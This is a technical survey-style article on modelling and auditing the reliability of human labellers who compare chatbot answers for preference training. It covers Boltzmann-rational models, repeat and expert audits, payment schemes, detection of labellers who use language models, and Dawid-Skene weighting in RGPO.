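B's score of 73% has at least two possible explanations. B may be careful but half as discerning as A. Or B may be just as discerning as A but guess on about 39% of pairs, since 88% on the rest and 50% on the guesses also average out at 73%. The two explanations predict different scores on other pairs. Suppose A gets 95% on an easier pair, which is a log-odds of 2.94. If B is half as discerning, B's log-odds are 1.47, which is a score of 81%. If B guesses on some pairs, B should score 77%.

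| A's score on the pair | B's score if half as discerning | B's score if guessing on 39% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 56% |
| 73% | 62% | 64% |
| 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 95% | 81% | 77% |
| 99% | 91% | 80% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 80% |

At 95%, the predictions differ by four percentage points. For that difference to equal two standard errors, B would have to give about 360 independent answers on such pairs if limited skill is the true explanation, or about 420 if guessing is. B would need to give more if the organiser didn't know A's scores and B's 73% exactly. In the reading exercise, nobody could judge more than 40 pairs.

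Far fewer answers are needed to tell the explanations apart on easier pairs. On pairs where A scores 99%, 26 answers are enough if B has limited skill, and 52 if B guesses. A careful labeller's score approaches 100% as the gap widens, even if their skill is modest. But someone who guesses on 39% of pairs gets half of those wrong, so their score levels off at about 80% even when the answer is obvious. Mistakes on very easy pairs are therefore nearly all due to inattention.

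Even a careful labeller makes mistakes on closer pairs if their skill is limited, but an inattentive one makes mistakes there too. An organiser therefore needs to use easy pairs first to find out how often the labeller guesses, and can then attribute any further shortfall on the closer pairs to limited skill. For example, if B almost never failed an easy pair but scored only 73% on closer pairs where A scored 88%, guessing could not explain the difference.

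Pairs can also be too close to be useful. Nordio and colleagues derive how much information one answer gives about a labeller's β. It equals the square of the utility gap, multiplied by the labeller's chance of being right and by the chance of being wrong. It is zero when the two items are equal, since even an expert can only guess, and tiny when the gap is so wide that everyone gets it right. It is highest when the labeller is right about 92% of the time.

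Even with ideal pairs and known utilities, the standard error is about 34% of β after 20 answers and 15% after 100. With pairs that the labeller gets right 73% of the time, the error after 20 answers is 51% of β, and with pairs they get right only 55% of the time, it is more than twice β. A labeller gets ideal pairs right 92% of the time, so they have roughly a one in five chance of answering all 20 correctly, in which case the best-fitting β is infinite.

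The survey describes a model that allows for both kinds of error, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. It assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry formula 90% of the time and choose at random otherwise, which limits everybody's score to 95% on the easiest pairs. This reduces the effect of occasional careless clicks on the utilities, but because the model assumes the same 10% for everyone, it can't identify which labellers are careless.

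### Estimating rationality and utility together

Giving every labeller the same β can put items in the wrong order even when no labeller is guessing. Suppose A, with a β of 2, compares text X with a reference text, and B, with a β of 1, compares text Y with the same reference. X is truly 1 unit harder than the reference and Y is 1.5 units harder, so A will pick X 88% of the time and B will pick Y 82% of the time. A fit that gives both labellers a β of 1 wrongly ranks X above Y, placing X at 2 and Y at 1.5, and more answers of the same kind will only make this order look more certain. A fit that estimates β can correct the mistake if A and B have judged enough other texts in common for the fit to estimate the ratio of their βs.

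If A and B share all the pairs equally, pooling their answers preserves the order of the items but distorts the distances between them. For a true gap of 1 the estimate is 1.42, and for a true gap of 3 it is 3.67, only 2.6 times as large. This distortion doesn't affect a ranking, but it may affect a program that uses the utilities as rewards, because such a program sometimes has to weigh one large gain against several small ones.

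Yamagata and colleagues developed an algorithm that jointly estimates the labellers' rationalities and the items' utilities, assuming that everyone shares the same utilities. They also analysed how assuming equal rationality affects the accuracy of the estimated utilities. In an experiment with advice about actions, agents built their policies using the estimated utilities as rewards, and the joint method performed better. They suggest that organisers could also use the rationality estimates to collect better feedback.

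A joint fit gives more weight to labellers with a high β. When two items have nearly equal utilities, one vote moves their estimated utilities apart in proportion to the labeller's β, and the information in the vote grows with β squared. One answer from A about a close pair therefore gives as much information as four from B. When the gap is wide, A's advantage shrinks and can even reverse, because A's answer is almost certain in advance.

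### How one program fits the model

Shejole and colleagues wrote a program, BoRaEM, for the Boltzmann-rational model and published the method in 2026. They define β on a range from −1, for a labeller who deliberately reverses the answers, to 1, for an ideal labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula. Rescaling the utilities can move an estimate outside this range because no step in the update formula keeps it inside.

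Fitting the model is awkward because β and the utilities multiply each other inside a logistic curve. The program introduces an extra unobserved variable for each comparison, chosen so that the logistic curve turns into a quadratic one, whose highest point has a simple formula. It then repeats three steps:

1. For each comparison, multiply the labeller's current β by the current utility gap to get η, and calculate κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η). This is 0.25 when η is 0 and gets smaller as the outcome becomes more predictable.
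2. For each labeller, let d be the utility of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The new β is the sum of the d's divided by twice the sum of κd².
3. With the new β's fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the utilities.

Suppose a labeller judges ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and picks the better item in seven. The d's add up to 7 − 3 = 4. If β starts at 1, κ is 0.231 and the new β is 4/4.62 = 0.87. The next round gives 0.85, and β stays there if the utilities don't change. This is correct because 0.85 is the log-odds of 70%.

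The program also uses a prior that pulls β towards 0, which has a large effect when there are few judgements. At the default setting, the same labeller gets a score of 0.58, while someone who picked the better item in 70 out of 100 such pairs would get 0.81. The prior helps the ranking because it stops a short lucky streak from carrying too much weight. But it also makes the score depend on how many judgements a person has made, as well as how good they are, so an organiser who paid people by score would underpay newcomers. The prior that Aczel and colleagues used for care rates has the opposite effect, since it treats newcomers as careful until their answers suggest otherwise.

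### How many comparisons are enough

Nordio and colleagues give the more encouraging theoretical result. Their method, QUITE, starts from the share of votes for each item in a pair, converts this into an estimated utility gap, and finds the utilities that best fit all the gaps. It then re-estimates the labellers' reliabilities and repeats the process. The aim is to put every two items in the right order if their utilities differ by more than ε, with at most a probability δ of failing. For N items, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to

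(N/ε²) · log(N/δ)

Doubling the number of items slightly more than doubles the work, and halving ε quadruples it. The work grew at the same rate in their earlier methods for identical labellers of known reliability. Unequal labellers therefore increase the work by at most a constant factor, although the size of that factor can't be determined from the formula. The result requires several people to judge each pair and assumes that nobody's β is negative, which fixes the direction of the ranking in advance.

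Like the care-rate method, Shejole and colleagues' program could settle on a poor solution. But they prove that, under certain conditions, any solution it can settle on within a round is close to the best one for that round. One condition is that all utilities lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The gap between two items is then at most 0.2, so even an ideal labeller would pick the better item no more than 55% of the time.

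The number of comparisons must also exceed a large multiple of the number of labellers times the number of items. For the reading exercise, that product is about 295,000, which is 25 times the 11,763 comparisons in the data. For the faces, it is 37 million, or 150 times the data. The precision needed for the theorem raises the requirement for both datasets by a further factor of several hundred thousand. A third condition is that no labeller's comparisons form a loop, such as X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X. With random pairs, a labeller will form a loop long before making as many comparisons as the second condition requires, so the two conditions can't realistically both hold, and the case for the program rests on its experiments.

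### Simulated labellers and real ones

In the main simulations, Shejole and colleagues drew each labeller's β at random between −1 and 1. With 500 labellers and 100 items, they varied the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 100,000. Models without labeller scores did badly throughout, and BoRaEM did better than Crowd-BT when there were fewer than 4,000 comparisons. Its lead also widened as the researchers spread 25,000 comparisons over more labellers, up to 8,000.

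These conditions favour the program in two ways. The simulated labellers followed the Boltzmann-rational formula exactly, whereas Crowd-BT assumes a different pattern of mistakes. About half of them also had a negative β, a far higher share of reversed labellers than an ordinary crowd is likely to contain. With half the labellers reversed, the average β is close to 0, so the choices overall barely favour either direction of the ranking, and a good score depends on the fit finding the correct ranking rather than its reverse. In the simulation without reversed answers, BoRaEM still did better than Crowd-BT up to about 10,000 comparisons, but it too did worse than the plain model when data were scarce.

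The methods differ much less on the comparisons made by people. The table shows the share of pairs put in the right order for the texts and faces, with the Boltzmann-rational fits added to the earlier results.

| Model | Reading texts | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 68.04% | 79.01% |
| Crowd-BT | 70.02% | 79.17% |
| Boltzmann-rational, fitted with BoRaEM | 69.59% | 79.21% |
| Boltzmann-rational, fitted by gradient steps | 69.53% | 79.20% |
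| The same idea with normally distributed errors | 69.30% | 79.17% |

Crowd-BT is ahead by 0.4 points on the texts and BoRaEM by 0.04 points on the faces. These differences are too small to show whether real labellers lack skill or lapse in attention, as we would expect from the A and B example with 19 judgements per labeller on the texts and 61 on the faces. BoRaEM has a clearer advantage in speed, taking about 7 seconds on the faces compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

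In the tests that added artificial labellers to the face data, the Boltzmann-rational programs held up best, followed by Crowd-BT. This is good evidence that the model can still work when some labellers choose at random or reverse their answers, but it doesn't test whether β correctly orders honest labellers by skill. The face data would allow that test, because the ages are known, but Shejole and colleagues reported only the accuracy of the rankings.

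### When one number per person is too few

Using a single β for each labeller assumes that they are equally discerning on every comparison and at all times. The survey mentions fatigue as one reason this may be wrong, and calls for better ways of estimating how rationality varies. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) makes β depend on the comparison, lowering it where a known bias is likely to distort people's judgement. For instance, a labeller who is swayed by a confident tone might deserve less trust on pairs where one answer sounds much more confident than the other, and full trust elsewhere.

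Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the wider assumption that people are noisily rational and give unbiased feedback is too simple. β controls only how much noise surrounds the right item, so changing it can't describe a bias towards the wrong one. As with a misread task, a bias that most of the crowd shares lowers the scores of the labellers who don't share it.

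The assumption of shared utilities causes a similar problem when tastes differ. A labeller might agree with the crowd when two answers differ in accuracy but prefer short answers where the crowd prefers long ones. If half the pairs differ in accuracy and half in length, with similar utility gaps, the agreements and disagreements cancel out. The fitted β is then about 0, the same as for someone choosing at random, even though this labeller made every choice deliberately.

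## Checking labellers when there is no right answer

Questions with known answers could distinguish unusual tastes from guessing, but most pairs of chatbot answers have no right answer. An organiser can still audit a labeller by having an expert judge some of the same pairs or by showing the labeller some pairs twice. Liu and colleagues, who model guessing as a coin flip, worked out how much each audit reveals and how an organiser could base pay on the results.

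### What each audit measures

Both audits try to estimate the care rate, h, in the formula h·p + (1 − h)/2, which Aczel and colleagues also used. Their p came from the gap between two utilities, but here p is the share of careful people who would choose answer A. A careful labeller is treated as a random draw from all careful people, so neither choice is a mistake on a pair that splits them 60 to 40.

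Suppose an expert chooses A with probability q. A careful labeller and the expert both choose A with probability p·q, and both choose B with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). A guesser matches the expert half of the time. Averaging over all pairs gives

agreement with the expert = 1/2 + m·h/2

where m is the average of 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2). It measures how far the expert and careful labellers share clear preferences. If they all make the same choice on every pair, m is 1. If careful people are evenly divided, m is 0. When the expert and the labellers each choose the more popular answer 73% of the time, as they would with a Bradley-Terry gap of 1, m is about 0.2. At 95% it is about 0.8.

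For the other audit, the organiser slips some pairs back into the labeller's queue and counts how often the two answers match. Guesses match half of the time. Careful answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. The result is

repeat agreement = 1/2 + h(1 − δ)/2

The result no longer depends on p, the population's split. A labeller with unusual but stable tastes isn't penalised, and the organiser doesn't need an expert.

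The second formula assumes that a labeller who was careful the first time will be careful again. If lapses are independent, the chance that both answers are careful is h², so h² should replace h in the formula. Without that change, the formula would give a labeller with a care rate of 0.8 a score of 0.64. The ranking of labellers stays the same, but an organiser who reads the score as the share of careful answers would underestimate nearly everyone.

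### How many checks each audit takes

The table compares a labeller who guesses on a fifth of the pairs with one who never guesses. The last column gives the number of checks at which the gap between their agreement rates equals two standard errors.

| Audit | Agreement at a care rate of 0.8 | Agreement at a care rate of 1 | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, close pairs (m = 0.2) | 58% | 60% | about 2,400 |
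| Expert, clear pairs (m = 0.8) | 82% | 90% | about 90 |
| Repeats (δ = 0.1) | 86% | 95% | about 60 |

On close pairs, even a perfectly careful labeller agrees with the expert only 60% of the time, so a careless one can't do much worse. A repeat is more informative than an expert check whenever 1 − δ is larger than m. Repeats also take less work, since each needs one more answer from the labeller and none of the expert's time. For someone who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, 60 repeats add 6% to the work.

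Liu and colleagues also considered an ideal auditor who knows the exact value of p for every pair and applies the best possible test. They calculated a lower limit on the sum of this auditor's two error rates, the chance of passing a careless labeller and the chance of failing a careful one. On three of four preference datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), reducing this limit to a reasonable level took 100 to 500 checks per labeller. The fourth, from Skywork, took far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear favourite.

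These numbers are consistent with the 2,400 in the table. An auditor who knows that careful people choose A 73% of the time only has to estimate how often this labeller chooses A. That would be 68% of the time at a care rate of 0.8 and 73% at a care rate of 1, and about 400 checks can distinguish the two. Checking against a human expert takes six times as many because the expert's verdict is just one opinion on a pair that divides people. Even a few hundred checks per labeller each week would be impractical, since a company that could afford that much expert time could have the experts label the data instead.

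Nobody knows the true probabilities for these datasets, so the calculation uses estimates. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, Liu and colleagues used published reward models and corrected their overconfidence. They sorted the predictions for half of the data into 30 equal groups and replaced each prediction with the share of pairs in its group where the first answer had won. If a model predicted 95% for a group where the first answer won only 70% of the time, the corrected probability was 70%. For HelpSteer, they derived the probabilities from human marks on five qualities, and for UltraFeedback, from GPT-4's marks.

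The corrected reward models probably make the audit look harder than it is. A probability of 55% may mean that careful people are almost evenly divided, or that the model missed a factual error any expert would catch. The correction also relies on labels that include guesses. If a fifth of the labels are guesses, then on a pair where 90% of careful people agree, only 82% of the labels will. The range of 100 to 500 therefore suits pairs that are matters of taste, such as two competent short histories of the bed from HelpSteer.

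### Do careful people agree with themselves?

The case for repeating questions depends on δ being small. Liu and colleagues set it at 0.02 in their main calculations about pay and tried values up to 0.2, but they simulated their labellers, and none of them answered the same question twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested whether people would make the same choices twice. People recruited on Prolific compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other didn't. Three days later, ten of these people judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases (68%). They stuck with their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called the answer much better, but in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called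 it slightly better, which is not far above chance.

If all ten labellers took full care, 68% agreement means δ is 0.64. Care rates of 0.8 and 1 would then give repeat agreement of 64% and 68%, and telling them apart would take about 700 repeats instead of 60. This is still fewer than the 2,400 expert checks, but far too many for routine use.

The true δ for a forced choice is probably lower. The study's scale included "about the same", so a labeller who moved from a slight preference to a tie counted as having changed sides. Ties made up 18% of the judgements in the main data. If ties were as common in the second round, and a forced choice would have split them evenly, agreement would have been about 77%. That would put δ at 0.46 and the number of repeats at about 280. The sample is also small, with 75 judgements from only ten people. Even if the judgements were independent, the margin of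 error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

Another possibility is that some of the ten were guessing. Labellers with a care rate of 0.4 and a δ of 0.1 would also agree with themselves 68% of the time. An organiser can estimate only the product h(1 − δ) from repeats, so they have to measure δ separately, for instance by having trusted staff repeat some comparisons. If δ is the same for everyone, the organiser can skip this step and still rank labellers correctly by how often they agree with themselves.

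Whether repeats have any advantage over expert checks depends on why people disagree. Liu and colleagues treat a 73–27 split as a difference between people with settled opinions. In the Bradley-Terry models of reading difficulty, each labeller's answer is itself random, with a 73% chance of picking the harder text each time. Two such answers from the same careful person would match only 61% of the time, which is also how often that person would agree with an equally skilled expert, so repeats would be no more informative than expert checks.

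The October result falls between these extremes. The lower agreement on slight preferences suggests that δ is larger for close pairs, although with so few answers the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, a labeller who happens to get close pairs will look careless, and organisers should have everyone repeat similarly close pairs.

### Careless labellers who pass

A labeller can also do well on repeats without taking care. One who guesses on every pair, but remembers and repeats 30% of their earlier answers, will have a repeat agreement of 65%. This is the same as for someone who takes care on a third of the pairs when δ is 0.1. Forgetting limits this problem. In an experiment by Wu, people compared texts, then had their choices secretly swapped, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. But a labeller who knows that matching answers earn money could keep notes.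 Leaving more time between the two showings makes remembering harder, but it also gives people more time to change their minds honestly.

A labeller who follows a fixed rule will agree perfectly with their earlier answers without remembering them. If the rule is to always pick the left-hand answer, an organiser can expose it by swapping the sides the second time, which reduces the labeller's repeat agreement to zero. Swapping doesn't expose a labeller who always picks the longer text. A preference for length doesn't prove laziness, since *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that relative length and the number of headings were the two strongest predictors of people's choices. Known-answer questions can distinguish a labeller who always picks the longer text from a careful one who often prefers it, if the shorter text is plainly better.

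IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* quotes a contractor who had worked for several AI firms and who either chose at random or picked the worst output on purpose. Repeats would catch the random choices but miss the deliberate ones, because a labeller who always picks the worse answer is consistent. An expert audit on clear pairs would catch both, since even that consistent labeller would agree with the expert less than half of the time.

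A labeller who passes the work to a language model may look more careful than an honest one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also had GPT-5.2 predict which answer each person would prefer, showing it every pair in both orders. On pairs where people had a strong preference, the model chose the same answer both times 78% of the time. When people judged such pairs twice, they agreed with themselves 74% of the time. The model's choice matched the person's only about 58% of the time, so a labeller who relied on it would pass a consistency audit while mostly supplying the model's opinions.

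### How many labellers use a language model

The best recent figures on chatbot use come from written survey answers, where copying from a chatbot saves more effort than it does in a comparison. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025. They flagged people who copied the survey's text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may have been running many accounts. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, though a drop from four people to none could be chance.

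Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowd-sourcing, 44 had noticed answers written by a language model. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

These rates may not carry over to pairwise comparisons. Clicking an answer is quicker than consulting a chatbot, so a lazy labeller may just guess. Xu and Malkin found some evidence of this. Only 67% of the people they suspected of using a language model passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, although every chatbot Xu and Malkin tried answered it correctly. Many of the suspects had probably used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves. Repeats would catch these people if they clicked through comparisons too. But using a chatbot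 saves much more time when the comparison involves reading two long chatbot answers.

Some labellers who train commercial chatbots use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their work for doing so. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that many people had been caught, according to IBTimes Australia. Mercor, a firm that supplies some of these labellers, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. These accounts don't establish how common the practice is, and they cover other work besides comparisons.

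Labellers who use AI to do their work are harder to catch when they only choose between two answers. Under OpenAI's internal rules, reviewers should look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work, but only speed can be checked when the labeller writes nothing. Software can record when a labeller copies text or leaves the page, but not when they photograph the screen with a phone.

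Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for agreement between labellers that a language model's answers can't explain. The organiser has a language model answer the same questions, then groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, the method counts how often a labeller agrees with another labeller on the same question, and subtracts how often their answers match on two different questions.

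On pairs where the model prefers answer A, honest labellers might choose A 70% of the time, and two honest labellers might agree on 75% of the pairs. Their answers to different pairs would match 58% of the time by chance, so their score is 75 − 58 = 17 percentage points. A labeller who copies the model always answers A on these pairs. This matches an honest labeller's answer 70% of the time, whether the two answers are to the same pair or different pairs, so the score is zero. A random guesser also averages zero.

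Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers by replacing some labellers with simulated cheats. Some cheats copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real labeller scored above a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods, including Dawid and Skene's. Some real labellers scored below the average cheat. They may also have been cheating, or may have had harder pairs to compare.

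The method works best when the organiser correctly guesses which language model the cheats are using. If they use a different one, conditioning on the guessed model doesn't remove all the opinions the two models share, so copied answers look like human agreement. The method also needs honest people to agree with each other more than a model's answers can explain. There is little such agreement on matters of pure taste, and there may be even less with newer models than with GPT-4 if the newer models' choices are closer to people's.

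### Paying for measured quality

Audits can encourage care as well as measure it. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the organiser announces how pay will depend on the audit, and the labeller then decides how much care to take. Taking care takes effort, and labellers dislike uncertain pay. The benchmark is what an organiser could achieve by observing the care rate directly. Any real payment scheme falls short of this benchmark, and Liu and colleagues study how quickly the shortfall shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows.

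They compare two schemes. A threshold bonus adds a fixed sum to base pay if enough repeats match, while linear pay adds a small amount for every match. The table shows how each would apply to labellers with different care rates, assuming 100 repeats, a δ of 0.1, and a bonus for at least 90 matches.

| Care rate | Average number of matches | Chance of the bonus | Average linear pay at $1 per match |
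|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.5 | under 1% | $72.50 |
| 0.6 | 77 | under 1% | $77 |
| 0.8 | 86 | 16% | $86 |
| 0.9 | 90.5 | 65% | $90.50 |
| 1 | 95 | 99% | $95 |

The bonus gives a labeller almost no reason to raise their care from 0.5 to 0.6, because the chance of getting it is negligible either way. The incentive to improve is strong near the threshold and weaker once the bonus is nearly certain. Under linear pay, each extra 0.1 of care earns $4.50 at every level.

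Liu and colleagues prove that the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(I·n·log n) for the best threshold bonus and 1/(I·n) for the best linear pay, where n is the number of checks and I is the amount of information in one check. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the first shortfall to about 44% of its former size and the second to 25%. They also prove that no payment scheme can improve on the linear rate. These results describe what happens as n grows large, so they don't establish that linear pay is better for an organiser who makes only 20 checks.

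The difference arises because a labeller just above the threshold can lose the whole bonus through one unlucky mismatch, and people who dislike risk want more money to accept such a deal. Under linear pay, the same mismatch costs one dollar. If labellers cared only about their average pay, the right linear scheme would reach the benchmark with any number of checks. However, that scheme may need a negative base payment, which amounts to charging people to work.

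Threshold bonuses do much better in a model where labellers can choose only from a few fixed levels of care. Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that the shortfall then shrinks exponentially, because the organiser only has to tell those levels apart. Liu and colleagues argue that care varies continuously, so labellers can always reduce it by an amount too small for an audit to detect.

The choice of audit matters as well as the payment scheme. The information in one check is

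I = c²/(1 − c²h²)

where c is m for an expert check and 1 − δ for a repeat. At a care rate of 0.94, which is the benchmark in their main example, a repeat with a δ of 0.1 carries about 70 times as much information as an expert check on close pairs. Linear pay based on expert checks would therefore need about 70 times as many of them for the same shortfall. With a δ of 0.64, the ratio is only 3.5.

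A wrong guess about δ undermines a bonus more than it does linear pay. If δ were 0.64, a perfectly careful labeller would average 68 matches out of 100 and almost never reach the 90 needed for the bonus. Linear pay would still reward care, though each extra 0.1 would add only $1.80.

An organiser also won't know in advance how labellers respond to different offers. Liu and colleagues simulated an organiser who tried 30 threshold bonuses over 1,500 rounds, with 100 repeats in each, and gradually favoured those that worked best. In the last 200 rounds, the organiser got 99.6% of the value of the best bonus on the list. That bonus required 85% of repeats to match and led the simulated labeller to choose a care rate of 0.82. An organiser who tried each bonus once and then stuck with the apparent winner got only 89%.

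All these results assume that labellers can get more matches only by taking more care. But a labeller who always picks the longer text matches on all 100 of 100 repeats, five more than a perfectly careful person averages when δ is 0.1. That labeller earns the highest pay under either scheme for almost no effort, so tying pay to repeat agreement makes such rules more tempting. An organiser could pay for matches only if the labeller also passes an expert audit on clear pairs. The pairs should be chosen so that the better answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one. Someone who judges by length would then agree with the expert about half the time.

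## Weighting labellers when training a language model

Repeat questions and expert checks take extra work. If several people have already judged the same pairs, an organiser can instead score the labellers from those judgements and use the scores in training. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present one such method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They object that ordinary DPO ignores how divided the votes on each pair were.

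RGPO was tested on two public collections. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers, some of them subject experts, and four people judged each pair. The version of HelpSteer2 used in the tests has 11,824 comparisons, typically with three to five judgements each.

### Dawid and Skene's method

RGPO scores labellers with Dawid and Skene's 1979 method. It treats each pair as a separate question whose true answer is A, B or a tie, whereas Crowd-BT gives each item a utility. It estimates how reliable labellers are by comparing the labels that different people gave the same pair. This suits chatbot data, where an answer rarely appears in more than one pair. But every pair needs several labels, so the same budget covers fewer pairs.

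Each labeller has a table of error rates, such as this invented one:

| True preference | Labeller says A | Labeller says tie | Labeller says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Tie | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Nobody knows the true preferences or the tables at the start, so the method estimates each from the other:

1. Guess the true preference for every pair, for instance from the share of votes for each option.
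2. Fill in each labeller's table by counting how often they gave each answer under each true preference. If a pair is 80% likely to favour A, 80% of the labeller's vote goes in the A row.
3. Guess the true preferences again. For each option, multiply its overall frequency by the chance, according to the tables, of every vote that people cast. Then rescale the three results to add up to 100%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

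Suppose four labellers all have the table above, and that 40% of pairs truly favour A, 40% favour B and 20% are ties. Three labellers say A and one says B. The result for A is 0.4 × 0.7³ × 0.1 = 0.0137, for a tie 0.2 × 0.35⁴ = 0.0030, and for B 0.4 × 0.1³ × 0.7 = 0.0003. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives A a probability of 81%, a tie 18% and B under 2%. When the method next updates the tables, it counts most of the vote for B as a mistake.

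If the four labellers split two to two, a tie is the most likely result, at 43%, although none of them called the pair a tie. Real labellers have different tables, so an even vote can still produce a winner. In MultiPref, four people split evenly over two answers about how to keep food warm, and RGPO picked answer A.

### From labeller scores to training weights

A labeller's score is the average of the three diagonal entries in their table, which is 57% in the example. RGPO takes the most probable option as each pair's true preference and drops the pairs that come out as ties. It then gives each remaining pair a weight. Ignoring anyone who voted for a tie, let P be the share of the total labeller score that belongs to people who chose A. Then

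s = 1 + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

weight = (1 + tanh(s))/2

The value of s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for a tie. The weight multiplies the pair's usual DPO penalty.

The formula reduces the influence of contested pairs only moderately. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly divided one gets 0.50, so the most contested pairs keep 57% of the influence of the clearest ones. The labeller scores have little effect on the weight. A three-to-one vote gives 0.59 when the scores are equal, and stays between 0.53 and 0.66 when they range from 0.5 to 0.8, as most did in MultiPref. The scores have no effect when the vote is unanimous, so four careless labellers who agree count as much as four careful ones. The error tables therefore matter mainly in choosing the winners and deciding which pairs to drop.

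### Gains and losses

Huang and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and evaluated them on two tests judged by another language model. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with answers from a version of GPT-4, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard compares answers to 500 difficult requests with those from an older version of GPT-4. The table shows the win rates with DPO, using the length-controlled rate for AlpacaEval 2.

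| Data | Language model | Test | Before preference training | Ordinary DPO | DPO with RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.28% | 35.55% | 38.30% |
| MultiPref | Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.90% | 43.70% | 46.60% |
| MultiPref | Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.12% | 50.82% | 51.95% |
| MultiPref | Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.40% | 78.20% | 77.10% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.28% | 28.78% | 31.82% |
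| HelpSteer2 | Llama | Arena-Hard | 36.90% | 35.00% | 36.70% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | AlpacaEval 2 | 49.12% | 44.34% | 46.42% |
| HelpSteer2 | Qwen | Arena-Hard | 74.40% | 74.80% | 76.90% |

RGPO improves on ordinary DPO in seven of the eight rows. On HelpSteer2, though, much of the improvement comes from doing less harm than ordinary DPO, which left the models worse than before in three of the four rows. RGPO still left them worse in two.

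Huang and colleagues also combined RGPO with SimPO and IPO, two relatives of DPO. RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, counting those on AlpacaEval 2's uncorrected win rate, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. The largest changes came with SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. There, RGPO raised the Llama model's Arena-Hard score from 6.1% to 26.1%, still well below the 36.9% the model scored with no preference training.

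### Where the improvement comes from

Huang and colleagues trained the Llama model on MultiPref with only the new labels, and again with only the weights, to separate their effects. They also tried a simpler filter that removed votes the labellers had marked as unsure or as guesses.

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Weights only | 35.77% | 42.50% |
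| New labels only | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| New labels and weights | 38.30% | 46.60% |
| Removing unsure votes | 36.08% | 45.20% |

The weights alone did not help, but the new labels accounted for 70% of the AlpacaEval gain and 59% of the Arena-Hard gain. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a simulation with 12 labellers. When no labeller did worse than chance, weighting votes by reliability was no better than a simple majority, but Dawid and Skene's method recovered 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points more of the true labels.

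One reason may be that weights proportional to accuracy differ too little between labellers. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets only 1.5 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. If there are two options, Dawid and Skene's multiplication gives the better labeller 5.4 times the weight, enough to outvote five of the less accurate labellers.

RGPO also labels 29% of MultiPref's pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a plain vote. Both versions drop ties before training, so RGPO trains on 7,424 pairs instead of 9,177. The number of pairs and the training time both fell by 19%. Huang and colleagues credit the faster training to cleaner data and better weighting, but having fewer pairs is enough to explain it.

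Some of the gain may therefore come from leaving out contested pairs, which doesn't require knowing anything about the labellers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They kept the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or averaged to no preference. Removing unsure votes is a weaker comparison because it took out only 4% of MultiPref's votes (1,712 of 41,844), but it still produced about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard. A fairer control would drop the 1,753 most evenly split pairs and train on the rest with ordinary majority labels.

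Chance may also explain some of the gain. Huang and colleagues tried dividing s by various constants before applying tanh. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 3 lowers the weight of a unanimous pair from 0.69 to 0.66 and leaves an even split at 0.50. This small change raised the AlpacaEval score from 36.40% to 39.08%, nearly as much as the whole improvement over ordinary DPO. They list one random seed in their settings, so random variation between training runs could produce a difference of this size.

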